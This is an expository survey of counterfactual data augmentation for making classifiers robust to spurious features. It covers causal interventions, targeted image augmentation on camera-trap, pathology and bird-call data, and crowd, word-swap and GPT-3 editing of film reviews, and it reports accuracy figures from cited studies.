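# Counterfactual data augmentation as a source of synthetic training environments

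## Proxy features, training environments and edited examples

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of training examples to a machine-learning model's training data. Each copy differs from the original in one chosen way and is labeled with the correct answer for the edited version. Researchers have used the method mostly on text and image classifiers, to keep them from relying on features that accompany the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere.

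An example's *label* is its correct answer, such as "positive" for a favourable film review or "cow" for a photograph of a cow. A *robust feature* is one whose relation to the label holds wherever people use the model. A *proxy feature*, often called a spurious feature in the literature, is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it, so the correlation can break later. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the usual illustration. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The animal's shape is the robust feature and the landscape is the proxy. Agents that learn from rewards can have a similar problem, called goal misgeneralization, in which they stay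 competent in new situations but pursue a proxy of the intended goal.

### What one source of data leaves open

If every cow in the collection stood on grass, a rule based on shape and a rule based on grass would give the same answer for every photograph, and more photographs from the same source would not separate them. A few exceptions, such as cows on sand, are not enough to show which feature is the real one. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows why with a small numerical example.

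Suppose a dataset has a yes/no label and two yes/no features, A and B. In the first case, A is robust and agrees with the label 75% of the time, while B is a by-product of the label and agrees with it 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the second case, B is robust and agrees with the label 85% of the time, while A is the by-product and agrees with it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Pooling the two halves gives exactly the same data in both cases. A and B both match the label in 63.75% of examples, only A does in 11.25%, only B in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. No learner can therefore tell from the pooled data which feature is robust.

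Keep the halves apart and the answer is easy to read off:

| | A matches label, first half | A matches label, second half | B matches label, first half | B matches label, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A is robust | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| If B is robust | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

Each half is an *environment*, a source of data with its own relation between proxy features and label. The robust feature's relation to the label does not change, so its column is the same in both halves. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point with the cows. If 80% of cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies, so a learner should discard it.

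Lin and colleagues go on to prove that, for any pooled data in which the proxy is related to the label, some other process with different robust features would have generated the same data. They also tested the consequence on pictures of coloured handwritten digits, using the digit's shape as the robust feature in one version and its colour in the other. In both versions the proxy agreed with the label only 10% of the time at test. A method called EIIL, which guesses the environments from pooled data, scored 67.2% when shape was robust and 17.8% when colour was. EIIL assumes that an ordinarily trained model relies on the proxy, which is true in only one of the two versions. Invariant risk minimization, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is best in every environment. Given the true environments, it scored 66.4% when shape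 was robust and 84.7% when colour was.

Having a second environment therefore helps a great deal, but researchers need a way to get one. Splitting a dataset at random doesn't create a second environment, because both halves follow the same distribution. Shuffling data before training, a common practice, destroys the information about sources that the comparison needs. Splitting on an arbitrary variable can produce halves that differ, but it may also introduce new proxies and disrupt the robust relation. A method can also need far more than two environments.

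### Interventions

Edits offer a way round the search, and the reason lies in the idea of an *intervention*, which means setting a feature to a chosen value regardless of what normally causes it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain it with a farmer's sprinkler. The season influences how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and sprinkler and rain together make the pavement slippery. A farmer who looks up the days on which the sprinkler ran for ten minutes gets days from particular seasons, with the rain that belongs to them. If she walks out and runs it for ten minutes herself, on whatever day it happens to be, the season has no say. Ordinarily, the probability of any combination of season, sprinkler time, rain and slipperiness is the product

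$$P(\text{season}) \times P(\text{sprinkler} \mid \text{season}) \times P(\text{rain} \mid \text{season}) \times P(\text{slipperiness} \mid \text{sprinkler}, \text{rain})$$

and under the intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(\text{sprinkler})$, it becomes

$$P(\text{season}) \times P(\text{rain} \mid \text{season}) \times P(\text{slipperiness} \mid \text{sprinkler}, \text{rain}).$$

The only change is that the term $P(\text{sprinkler} \mid \text{season})$, which tied the sprinkler to the season, has gone.

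Cows appear on grass in photographs because farmers keep them there. Cutting a cow out of a photograph and pasting it onto a beach removes this link between animal and background but leaves everything else about how the data is generated unchanged, including how people label the animal. Arjovsky and colleagues define an intervention as replacing one or more of the equations that generate the data. Every intervention creates a new environment, and the intervention is valid if the expected label, given the label's direct causes, doesn't change. Edited photographs can therefore serve as a training environment even if no real place would produce them.

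Unlike a newly collected photograph from the beach, an edited image also keeps everything else about the particular example. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) formalizes this by dividing the factors that generate an image into content and style. An edit changes only the mechanism behind style and keeps the actual values of all the chance influences that produced the original, so the result is what that same image would have been with a different style. The original and its edited version form a *counterfactual pair*. There is some evidence that the pairing matters in practice. In *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021), Sauer and Geiger generated images with separate controls for an object's shape, its texture and the background. Their classifiers did better when trained on sets of images that shared the same random noise and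 differed in the controlled features than when every image had fresh noise. They hypothesize that the shared-noise sets give a more stable training signal.

An edit is equivalent to an intervention only under certain conditions, which real edits often don't fully meet. *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* (2023) requires that nothing else in the model cause the content and that the style features not cause one another. Backgrounds come fairly close to meeting the second condition. Text is further from meeting it, since moving a story from a country house to a haunted one changes which events and adjectives are plausible. The same paper distinguishes a perfect intervention, which draws the feature's new value independently of everything else, from a shift, which only adds noise to the old value. Swapping in a random background is a perfect intervention,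 while making the pasture a little browner is a shift that preserves much of the old link between cow and grass.

### Edits that keep the label and edits that flip it

A *label-preserving edit* changes a proxy feature and keeps the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives a text example, in which a classifier predicts a diagnosis from patient records. The records come from several hospitals that differ in house style and in how common the condition is, and the classifier ends up giving weight to formatting markers. The edit rewrites a record as another hospital would have written it, with the diagnosis unchanged. For images, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, kept the object and the label but replaced the background, for instance by shuffling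 its pixels.

A *label-flipping edit* is a minimal change to a robust feature that makes a different label correct. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite verdict applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One review complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The revision changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. Chang and colleagues edited images by removing the object and filling the hole to match its surroundings. This is a weaker flip, because removing a cow from a picture does not turn it into a picture of another class. They label the edited image "not cow", and the training penalty grows with the probability that the model still gives to "cow".

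Label-preserving edits train a model to ignore a feature, such as a hospital's style or the background, by varying it while the label stays the same. Label-flipping edits train a model to use a feature by changing a few decisive words and the label with them. They also train it to ignore proxies, because when an editor changes only the words that decide the label, every proxy in the rest of the text appears with both labels.

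Chang and colleagues trained models on nine broad classes of photographs and tested them on images in which each object stood on a background from a different class. Ordinary training gave 47.5% accuracy on these images and 82.0% on unaltered ones. Adding training images with shuffled backgrounds raised accuracy on the mismatched images to 53.3%, adding images with the objects removed raised it to 50.0%, and adding both raised it to 54.2%. A misleading background increased the predicted probability of its own class by 10.1 percentage points after ordinary training, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with removed objects. On this measure, removing objects, which flips the label, reduced reliance on backgrounds more than shuffling backgrounds, which was designed for that purpose. They explain that shuffling helped partly by giving the model more pictures of the objects to learn from.

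### An invented example with film reviews

In a made-up example, 90 of 100 positive film reviews are of romances and 10 are of horror films. Among 100 negative reviews, these numbers are reversed. A rule that labels every romance positive and every horror film negative is right for 180 of the 200 reviews. Counterfactual augmentation then adds a copy of every review with the genre swapped and the label kept.

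| | Positive, romance | Positive, horror | Negative, romance | Negative, horror | Genre rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 180 of 200 |
| Genre-swapped copies | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 20 of 200 |
| Together | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 of 400 |

The copies are an environment in which the genre rule is nearly always wrong, and over the whole set it does no better than chance. Suppose a second rule uses the reviewer's verdict, but misreads sarcasm and mixed opinions often enough that it is right on only 170 of the 200 original reviews, fewer than the genre rule. The swap does not change the verdict, so the second rule is also right on 170 of the copies. That makes 340 out of 400, far more than the genre rule gets right.

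In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) use a linear model to partly explain why a model would rely on genre even when the text contains the verdict. In the linear model, a robust feature and a proxy share a hidden common cause, and the label depends only on the robust feature. If the learner measures the robust feature exactly, least-squares regression gives the proxy a weight of zero. As measurement noise in the robust feature grows, more weight shifts to the proxy. They argue that a neural network's imperfect grasp of a text acts like such noise. Genre is easier to read than a verdict. They acknowledge that extending the linear model to real text is speculative.

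Label-flipping edits would have given the same table. Rewriting each of the 200 reviews to reverse its verdict but keep its genre gives 10 positive and 90 negative reviews of romances, and 90 positive and 10 negative reviews of horror films.

Something similar happened with the real reviews. A linear classifier that Kaushik and colleagues trained on 1,707 originals had "horror" among its most negative words and "romantic" among its most positive. It scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0% on revised ones. With the revised reviews added to its training data, it scored 83.7% and 87.3%, and the genre words lost their weight. Training on the same total number of unedited reviews gave 85.1% and 54.3%, so more unedited data helped little on the revised reviews, where the proxy failed. The 87.3% should be discounted somewhat, because the revised training and test reviews came from the same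 editing exercise and the classifier could have learned the editors' habits. BERT, a stronger language model, could tell originals from revisions 77.3% of the time.

The two kinds of edit do differ in how they affect features that nobody thought about. Suppose the invented positive reviews also tend to be long, and a rule based on length is right for 140 of 200 reviews. Swapping genres leaves length unchanged, so the rule is right for 280 of 400, the same rate as before. Flipping verdicts while keeping length would reduce that to 200 of 400, even if nobody had noticed length. But flipping has a different weakness, because many features of a review can indicate its verdict. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers who follow simple patterns may edit only a few of these robust features. The rest then appear with both labels,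 just as a proxy would.

How many of the features that a model could rely on can edits be made to cover? And who decides which features those are?

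## Choosing which features to vary and which to leave alone

Usually a person decides which features to vary by reasoning about how the data came about. They write down what causes what, including the label, and mark the links that may be different where people will use the model. They then vary the features that depend on those links, as long as those features do not affect the label.

In the photographs of cows and camels, the country influences both which animals live there and what the landscape looks like. Photographs from other countries could pair animals and landscapes differently, but a cow would still have the shape of a cow. An editor can therefore vary the background but should leave the animal alone.

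### When an edit simulates an intervention

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, use this example to work out when editing a finished photograph has the same effect as an intervention. A real intervention would mean moving a cow to a desert, or sand to a pasture, before anyone took the picture. Let $h_d$ be the features that come from the environment, such as the colours of the landscape, let $h_y$ be the features that come from the label, such as the animal's shape, and let $f$ be the process that turns both into a picture. An edit, written $\mathrm{aug}$, simulates an intervention if

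$$\mathrm{aug}(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(\mathrm{do}(h_d), h_y).$$

Editing a finished picture must give the same result as changing the environment's features before the picture exists and leaving the label's features alone. Rotating a picture of a handwritten 4 comes close to meeting this condition, because the result looks like a 4 that somebody wrote at an angle, but a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Randomly recolouring a whole photograph of a cow meets the condition only if the colour of the cow's coat doesn't matter.

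Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually no way to check the condition on real data. An editor may miss some of the environment's features or change some of the label's by mistake. They simulated both mistakes using linear models with five environment features and five label features. Adding noise to all five environment features matched the error of a model trained only on the label features. Adding noise to the label features raised the error. But models with noise on at least three environment features still did better than a model without augmentation, in some cases even when noise was also added to label features.

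They also propose a way to choose from a list of ten ready-made edits, such as rotation, hue changes and horizontal flips. For each edit, they train a classifier to recognize which environment an image comes from, then pick the edit that makes it least accurate. On handwritten digits in which each environment had its own angle, rotation cut the classifier's accuracy to 64.7%, while the next best edit, vertical flipping, cut it only to 88.8%. Training a digit classifier with random rotations then raised its average accuracy on an angle absent from training from 85.7% to 95.9%.

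The test was much less decisive on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. All ten edits left the environment classifier between 96.0% and 97.0% accurate, so the choice of four colour edits rested on differences of a few tenths of a point. Those four edits still raised accuracy on an unfamiliar style from 67.1% to 74.9%. The test also measures how much information an edit removes about the environment but ignores how much it removes about the label, so an edit that blackened every picture would score best. Ilse and colleagues avoided this by limiting the strength of each edit in advance, which again takes judgment.

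Applying all ten edits together gave 70.5% accuracy on the rotated digits and 58.8% on PACS, both worse than with no edits. On PACS, random rotation alone lowered accuracy substantially. Ilse and colleagues explain that people and animals in pictures are usually upright, which a model can use to recognize them. Rotating a picture keeps its label but removes this information, so keeping the label is not a sufficient reason to make an edit.

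The opposite mistake is to vary features that were never proxies. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) treats augmentation as a soft intervention, which changes how a feature is generated without fixing its value. In a linear example, label-preserving augmentation reduces the bias from a hidden common cause if and only if it perturbs the input along proxy features. Otherwise, the causal effect estimate should get no worse, but it doesn't improve. This guarantee doesn't cover predictive accuracy, so it is consistent with the loss of accuracy on rotated people.

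### Counterfactual invariance

An editor who has chosen a feature also needs to say what the model should do when it changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, provide a definition. Let $X$ be a text and $Z$ something that should not influence predictions about it, such as the genre of the film under review. $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A model $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

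$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

apart from cases that have probability zero. The two texts are a counterfactual pair. If editors can produce such pairs accurately, training a model to give both texts the same answer enforces the definition directly.

Ordinary data never contains both texts, so without edits a developer can only look for a statistical sign of invariance. The sign to look for depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. A film reviewer has an opinion and then writes a text to express it, so the star rating causes the text. Readers vote a product review "helpful" after reading it, so the text causes the number of votes. Veitch and colleagues prove that if the label causes the text, an invariant model's predictions are independent of $Z$ *among examples with the same label*. If the text causes the label, and $Z$ and the label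 are related through a hidden common cause, the predictions are independent of $Z$ *overall*.

In the invented film reviews from earlier, 90% of the romances and 10% of the horror films got praise. A model that read every verdict correctly and ignored genre would answer "positive" in those same proportions. A rule that both genres must get the same share of positive answers would penalize this model, even though it makes no mistakes. A rule that requires equal shares only among reviews with the same label would not, because the model answers "positive" for every positive review and no negative review, whatever the genre.

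When a model predicts helpful votes, it can be right to require equal scores for positive and negative reviews overall but wrong to require them within each label. Veitch and colleagues suppose that books tend to get positive reviews and that book buyers are also quicker to click "helpful". Positive reviews then get more votes for a reason unrelated to their quality. A model that used only the parts of the text that sentiment doesn't affect would rate positive and negative reviews helpful equally often. But among reviews with many votes, the negative ones probably had to be better written to get that many, so the model should score them higher.

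Veitch and colleagues trained the language model BERT with a penalty for predictions that varied with the irrelevant feature, either overall or among examples with the same label. One task was to predict from a review whether a product belonged in the clothing category, with sentiment as the irrelevant feature. Because the category influences the text, the theory favours the within-label penalty. When they tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives, the within-label penalty had made predictions less sensitive to the swaps, while the overall penalty had made them more sensitive. On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words like "not" are a proxy for contradiction, the within-label penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group of examples where the model did worst, and the overall penalty didn't help.

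Editors don't need to pick a penalty, but they do have to decide what to do with features that depend on the one they vary. A very enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful, so sentiment affects the votes through detail. If an editor made the review less enthusiastic, cut the detail accordingly and kept the vote count, the model would learn to ignore detail as well as sentiment. Veitch and colleagues show that a counterfactually invariant model excludes such features even when they are useful in every environment. In their view, whether to count these features as spurious is up to each analyst and depends on the use.

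### Four kinds of feature and three strategies

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, study a common case in which it is wrong to randomize everything that differs between environments. Ecologists photograph wild animals with camera traps, which are cameras fixed in one place, and use a model to identify the species. Pictures from one camera share nearly the same background. Some details of that background, such as the number of trees, don't help identify species at other cameras. But the background also shows whether the camera is in a dry Kenyan savanna or a Guatemalan forest, which helps identify the animal because wild African elephants, for example, don't live in Guatemala. The animals are often blurred, distant or half hidden, so the habitat can be necessary for identifying them.

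Gao and colleagues sort features by whether they vary between environments, which they call domains, and whether they are related to the label across all environments:

| | Related to the label | Unrelated to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution in every environment | $x_{\text{obj}}$: the animal itself | $x_{\text{noise}}$: which way the animal faces |
| Differs between environments | $x_{\text{d:robust}}$: the habitat | $x_{\text{d:spu}}$: details of one camera's background |

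Both features in the left-hand column are robust, and background details are the proxy. These details are unrelated to species across all possible cameras, but in a limited set of training cameras some of them correlate with some species by chance. Adding more pictures from the same cameras doesn't remove the correlation.

Some process $f$ combines the four features into an image. Writing a prime for a feature that the augmentation replaces with a random value, the three strategies are

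$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{generic:} \quad & f(x_{\text{obj}}, x'_{\text{noise}}, x_{\text{d:robust}}, x_{\text{d:spu}}) \\
\text{domain-invariant:} \quad & f(x_{\text{obj}}, x_{\text{noise}}, x'_{\text{d:robust}}, x'_{\text{d:spu}}) \\
\text{targeted:} \quad & f(x_{\text{obj}}, x_{\text{noise}}, x_{\text{d:robust}}, x'_{\text{d:spu}}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Generic augmentation, such as flipping pictures horizontally, leaves the proxy in place, while domain-invariant augmentation removes both the proxy and the habitat. Targeted augmentation removes only the proxy, and Gao and colleagues prove that this lets a linear model generalize from fewer environments.

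They tested the idea on three datasets. iWildCam has camera-trap pictures of 182 classes from 243 training cameras. The targeted edit cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty picture from another camera that has also recorded that species. Camelyon17 has patches from microscope slides of tissue, and the task is to detect whether a patch contains a tumour. Hospitals stain their slides in slightly different colours, which is the proxy. They also see patients at different stages of cancer, which affects how the cells look and is informative, so the targeted edit varies only the stain colour. BirdCalls has recordings of 31 bird species from nine training microphones. The targeted edit pastes a call onto a background recording from the same region, which keeps habitat sounds such as local insects, and then varies the colour of the spectrogram to imitate different microphone settings.

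All tests used cameras, hospitals or microphones absent from training. Camelyon17 results are reported as average accuracy. The other two use macro F1, which scores each species on missed and false identifications and then averages the scores, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| | No augmentation | Best competing method | Targeted edit | Edit that also randomized habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
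| iWildCam, macro F1 | 30.2% | 33.3% | 36.5% | 34.7% |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 65.2% | 75.3% | 90.5% | – |
| BirdCalls, macro F1 | 27.8% | 31.8% | 37.8% | 33.7% |

The competing methods included generic augmentations, such as mixing two images or blanking out part of one, and methods that push a model to represent all environments alike. The best of these were RandAugment, a generic method, on both image datasets and random frequency filters on BirdCalls. Invariant risk minimization, which did well on the coloured digits when it had the true environments, scored 27.8%, 62.4% and 28.3% on the three datasets, no real improvement over ordinary training.

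### Randomizing too much

The last column of the table shows results for the edits without the restriction on backgrounds, so an elephant could be placed in any forest and a Hawaiian bird's song could be combined with background sound from the Amazon. Removing the restriction lowered scores by 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls, but the unrestricted edits still beat every competing method. On iWildCam, changing backgrounds without the restriction accounted for 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained over ordinary training, and the restriction accounted for the rest.

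On BirdCalls, testing only on new recordings from the training microphones would have hidden the loss, because the unrestricted edit scored 76.0% there and the restricted one 75.6%. On iWildCam, the loss was visible on new pictures from the training cameras, where the unrestricted edit scored 47.1% and the restricted one 50.2%.

The restriction relied on fairly crude knowledge, since pasting animals only onto backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species roughly matches habitats. Gao and colleagues compared it with a version that used approximate coordinates to keep each animal within its own country, and the two scored almost the same (36.5% and 36.7%).

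### Attempts to do without an expert

One alternative is to pretrain a network on unlabelled images from the environment where people will use it. In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) pretrained networks to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image, using unlabelled images from old and new environments, and then trained them on the labelled images. This raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 65.2% to 91.4%, about as much as Gao and colleagues achieved by varying the stain colour, and nobody had to identify stain colour as the proxy. On iWildCam it raised macro F1 only from 30.4% to 31.2%. Qu and Xie attribute the difference to how the generic alterations relate images to one another. Pretraining should help when images that differ in both class and environment are harder to confuse than images that differ in only one, which was not the case on iWildCam.

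Qu and Xie design targeted edits by finding a feature on which the training data and the new data differ, then changing the training examples to match the new data. Adding these edits after pretraining beat the best earlier results by 0.9 points on iWildCam and 1.1 on Camelyon17. In one task, astronomers had labels only for nearby, bright objects but needed to classify distant, faint ones. The edit recalculates how a nearby object would look from further away, where its light is shifted towards longer wavelengths. In a second task, the amount of this *redshift* was itself the quantity to predict, so the same edit would change the correct answer. Whether an edit preserves the label therefore depends on the task as well as the dataset.

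A follow-up, *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tries to replace the expert with a general rule about images. The method splits each image into wave patterns, each with a strength (*amplitude*) and a position (*phase*). Phase preserves most of the outlines of objects, while amplitude carries much of the style. The method mixes the amplitude of a labeled image with that of an unlabeled image from the new environment, keeps the labeled image's phase, and then blends in some of the unlabeled image's pixels.

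The method scored 36.3% on iWildCam, 96.3% on Camelyon17 and 38.3% on BirdCalls. These scores are close to or above those of Gao and colleagues, but they aren't directly comparable because the method also uses pretraining and unlabeled data from the new environment. The same procedure reached 91.4% on Camelyon17 without the edits. Blending only pixels reduced the Camelyon17 score to 69.8%, and Wang and colleagues report that performance depends on tuning the mixing proportions.

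*D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later method from the same group, uses the model itself to decide what to vary. It measures how strongly the model's error responds to each amplitude and mixes the most sensitive ones most heavily. Its reported gains over other generic methods are 2.1 points on iWildCam, 4.2 on Camelyon17, 5.6 on BirdCalls and 9.3 on Galaxy10, a set of galaxy images from two telescopes.

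But sensitivity only shows what the model relies on, and a model should be sensitive to a feature that determines the label. EIIL, which guesses environments, failed on the coloured digits for a similar reason when colour was the robust feature. D-GAP keeps the phase and caps the mixing, which should limit the damage from a wrong guess. Still, both frequency methods assume that style doesn't determine the label. This is reasonable for stain colours but would be wrong for a task where colour determines the label.

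### What the editor has to know

All of these methods need some knowledge of what the label depends on, which is what the learner was supposed to find out. A better algorithm can't remove this need, because Lin and colleagues proved that the same pooled data can come from processes with different robust features. The missing information has to come from outside the pooled data. It can come from an expert, from people who say which features are irrelevant to them, from labeled or unlabeled data from other environments, or from a general assumption such as the one about phase and amplitude.

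However, the editor needs to know much less than the finished model has to learn. The people who made the iWildCam edits only had to know that an animal's habitat is relevant and the exact scenery behind it isn't. They didn't have to describe what distinguishes 182 classes of picture. Similarly, an expert can rule out stain colour without being able to write down a rule for recognizing tumours. The approach is therefore most useful when it is easier to name something irrelevant than to describe everything relevant, as it often is with images.

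The choice is harder when the same feature is partly a proxy and partly informative, like the background of a camera-trap picture or the enthusiasm of a review. The editor then has to separate the two parts and needs a tool that can change one without changing the other. For iWildCam, this required outlines of every animal, which another research group had already produced with automatic detection software. For Camelyon17, it required a formula that separates the colours of the individual stains.

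## Editing text and images

In a photograph, an outline around the animal shows an editor what to change and what to leave alone. Text has no such outline, because a reviewer's opinion is spread across adjectives, asides and jokes and mixed with remarks about plot and genre. Kaushik and colleagues therefore had people do the editing, and later researchers looked for cheaper editors.

### Crowd workers

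In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the US, had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rate above 97%. From a standard collection of film reviews, they dropped the longest fifth to keep the work manageable, then drew 2,500 at random, half of them positive. Two workers revised each review to reverse its verdict. Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2% because the verdict hadn't changed or the text was spam. For 60 reviews, neither revision was acceptable. The other 2,440 went into the dataset, each with one revision picked at random.

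Workers earned $0.65 per revision, which took about five minutes. Two workers revised each review and the dataset includes only one of the two revisions, so a usable pair cost about $1.30, not counting the researchers' reading time.

For that price, people make changes that no list of words would contain. Workers turned praise into sarcasm by putting quotation marks around it, and changed a "fantastic" underwater world to one that was "supposed to be fantastic". Where a reviewer conceded that a film had hardly any action, a worker added that it also gave viewers hardly any reason to keep watching past ten minutes.

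Two workers given the same review mostly changed different words. Of the positions that at least one of them changed, both changed only 25.5%. This share was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16.2% for the longest ones. There are many small ways to reverse the sentiment of a long review, and each pair in the dataset records just one.

The edits also helped on text that the workers never touched, where learning their habits can't help a model. BERT trained on about 3,400 film reviews, half of them revised, scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, 82.9% on tweets and 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Trained on the same number of unedited reviews, it scored 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3%. Four other types of model mostly improved too, though one did slightly worse on the Amazon reviews.

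Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs for natural language inference. In this task, a model decides whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. One group of workers revised the hypothesis and kept the premise, and another did the reverse. Three other workers checked each result, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

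A known flaw of the original pairs was that a model could often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. After training on 8,300 original pairs, a model that saw only the hypothesis was right 60.2% of the time. With a training set of the same size made up mostly of revised pairs, this fell to 44.0%, because the same hypothesis now appeared with different premises and labels. The same change in training data improved the accuracy of BERT, which saw both sentences, from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with revised premises. Without this shortcut, BERT's accuracy on original pairs fell from 77.8% to 73.5%.

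In another test, the researchers deleted from the original reviews every passage that a worker had changed, and trained models on the text the workers had left unchanged. This text was compatible with either label, yet three types of model still predicted the original label 58% to 60% of the time, while BERT did no better than guessing.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which minimal edits often failed to make models more robust.

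### Swapping words for their opposites

The simplest way to reverse a review's sentiment is to replace a word like "boring" with "interesting" and leave the rest unchanged. The hard part is finding the words that express the sentiment. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) found these words by comparing sentences with opposite labels.

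They first trained an ordinary classifier and listed the words to which it gave the most weight. The list mixed robust words with proxies. In their data, "free" counted heavily against a book because free books often got bad reviews, and "movie" counted against a film while "film" counted in its favour. To separate the two kinds, they deleted a listed word from a sentence and searched for a sentence with the opposite label that was nearly identical after one of its own listed words was deleted. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" match almost perfectly, which suggests that "amazing" and "boring" decide the label. A word passed if its best match scored above 0.95 on a similarity scale. Human annotators agreed with 27 of the 32 words that passed for film reviews.

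A program then looks up an antonym for each of these words and accepts it only if the first classifier gave it a weight of the opposite sign. The program replaces every such word in a review with its antonym and flips the label. Wang and Culotta compared several sources of edited reviews, using the film reviews and human revisions from Kaushik and colleagues and a simple classifier based on which words occur.

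| Edited reviews added to training | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on human-revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Word swaps, words found automatically | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Word swaps, 282 words chosen by annotators | 77.3% | 85.7% |
| Crowd workers' revisions | 81.8% | 86.9% |

With 282 well-chosen words, the swaps did almost as well on revised reviews as 1,707 human revisions. Most of the benefit came from about the first 100 words, so it took little of an annotator's time.

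However, accuracy on the original reviews fell. Wang and Culotta explain that the proxies still work there and the new classifier relies on them less. This can't be the whole explanation, because the crowd workers' revisions broke the same links without lowering accuracy. Some of the loss probably occurred because the swaps were crude. On a set of Kindle book reviews, swaps based on annotators' words lowered accuracy on original reviews from 88.8% to 75.2% and raised it on revised ones from 51.4% to 72.0%.

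Howard and colleagues describe how the swap can go wrong. One reviewer wrote sarcastically that it was "amazing" that the makers of a *Wuthering Heights* adaptation had dared to use the title. The swap changed "amazing" to "unimpressive", so the review was as hostile as before but now counted as positive. Another reviewer wrote that "unfortunately" he had to rent a games console, although he loved the game. The swap made the rental fortunate and left his praise for the game intact.

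### Language models as editors

A language model can rewrite a whole passage and keep it grammatical, but Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) found in *CORE* that GPT-3 tended to rely on a few simple changes. When they asked it to reverse the relation between two sentences, it used negation about twice as often as their own method did (1,400 edits against 691).

Their method finds words for GPT-3 to use when it edits a text. They first train a search tool on human-edited pairs to place a text close to its label-flipped revision and far from paraphrases with the same meaning. Given a review that calls a sequel opaque and boring, the tool searches about 8 million sentences from other reviews and may return "The most delightful trailer ever". That sentence has the right sentiment but is about something else, so it would make a poor counterfactual by itself. The method therefore passes only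 its content words to GPT-3. The prompt also contains the review, the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues wrote for their crowd workers, and four worked examples.

Dixit and colleagues edited the 1,700 film reviews that the crowd workers had revised and added their versions to the full training set of a model called DeBERTa. They tested the model on several kinds of text.

| Added to training | Tweets | Sentences from other film reviews | Human-revised reviews |
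|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% | 84.6% | 83.8% |
| Crowd workers' revisions | 75.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Retrieved sentences without editing | 74.1% | 88.3% | 80.9% |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 75.9% | 88.4% | 86.2% |
| Retrieval and GPT-3 together | 78.1% | 90.8% | 86.4% |

The crowd workers' revisions worked best only on the last test, which consists of other crowd workers' revisions from the same exercise. On tweets and other film reviews, GPT-3 with retrieval did better. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts in natural language inference, GPT-3's edits without retrieval lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 64.4%, while GPT-3 with retrieval raised it to 72.6%.

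These gains came from data with many errors. Dixit and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found wrong labels in 41% of the edited film reviews and 40% of the sentence pairs. They conclude that variety matters more than clean labels. But the edited reviews made up only about 7% of the training data, so mislabeled ones made up less than 3%. A dataset with a larger share of edits might suffer more.

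The 41% was measured in 2022 on a model that is now several generations old. Current language models follow such instructions far better and probably make fewer mistakes, but anyone who uses one should measure the rate again, because it depends on the task as well as the model. Film reviews in this dataset average 233 words, and if an editor reverses only some of the opinions in a long review, the resulting text has no clear label. Rewriting clinical notes raises further difficulties, which require matched examples of the same patient's record.

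Retrieval can also help human editors. Dixit and colleagues asked crowd workers to revise 200 sentence pairs with or without retrieved sentences to look at. Those who saw retrieved sentences changed the original wording much more.

### Edits that change most of the sentence

Human revision, word swaps and retrieval are all used to make small changes. Howard and colleagues (2022) argue that small changes often produce stilted text, and that looser edits give the model more natural language to learn from. Their method writes a new sentence about the same subject with the opposite label.

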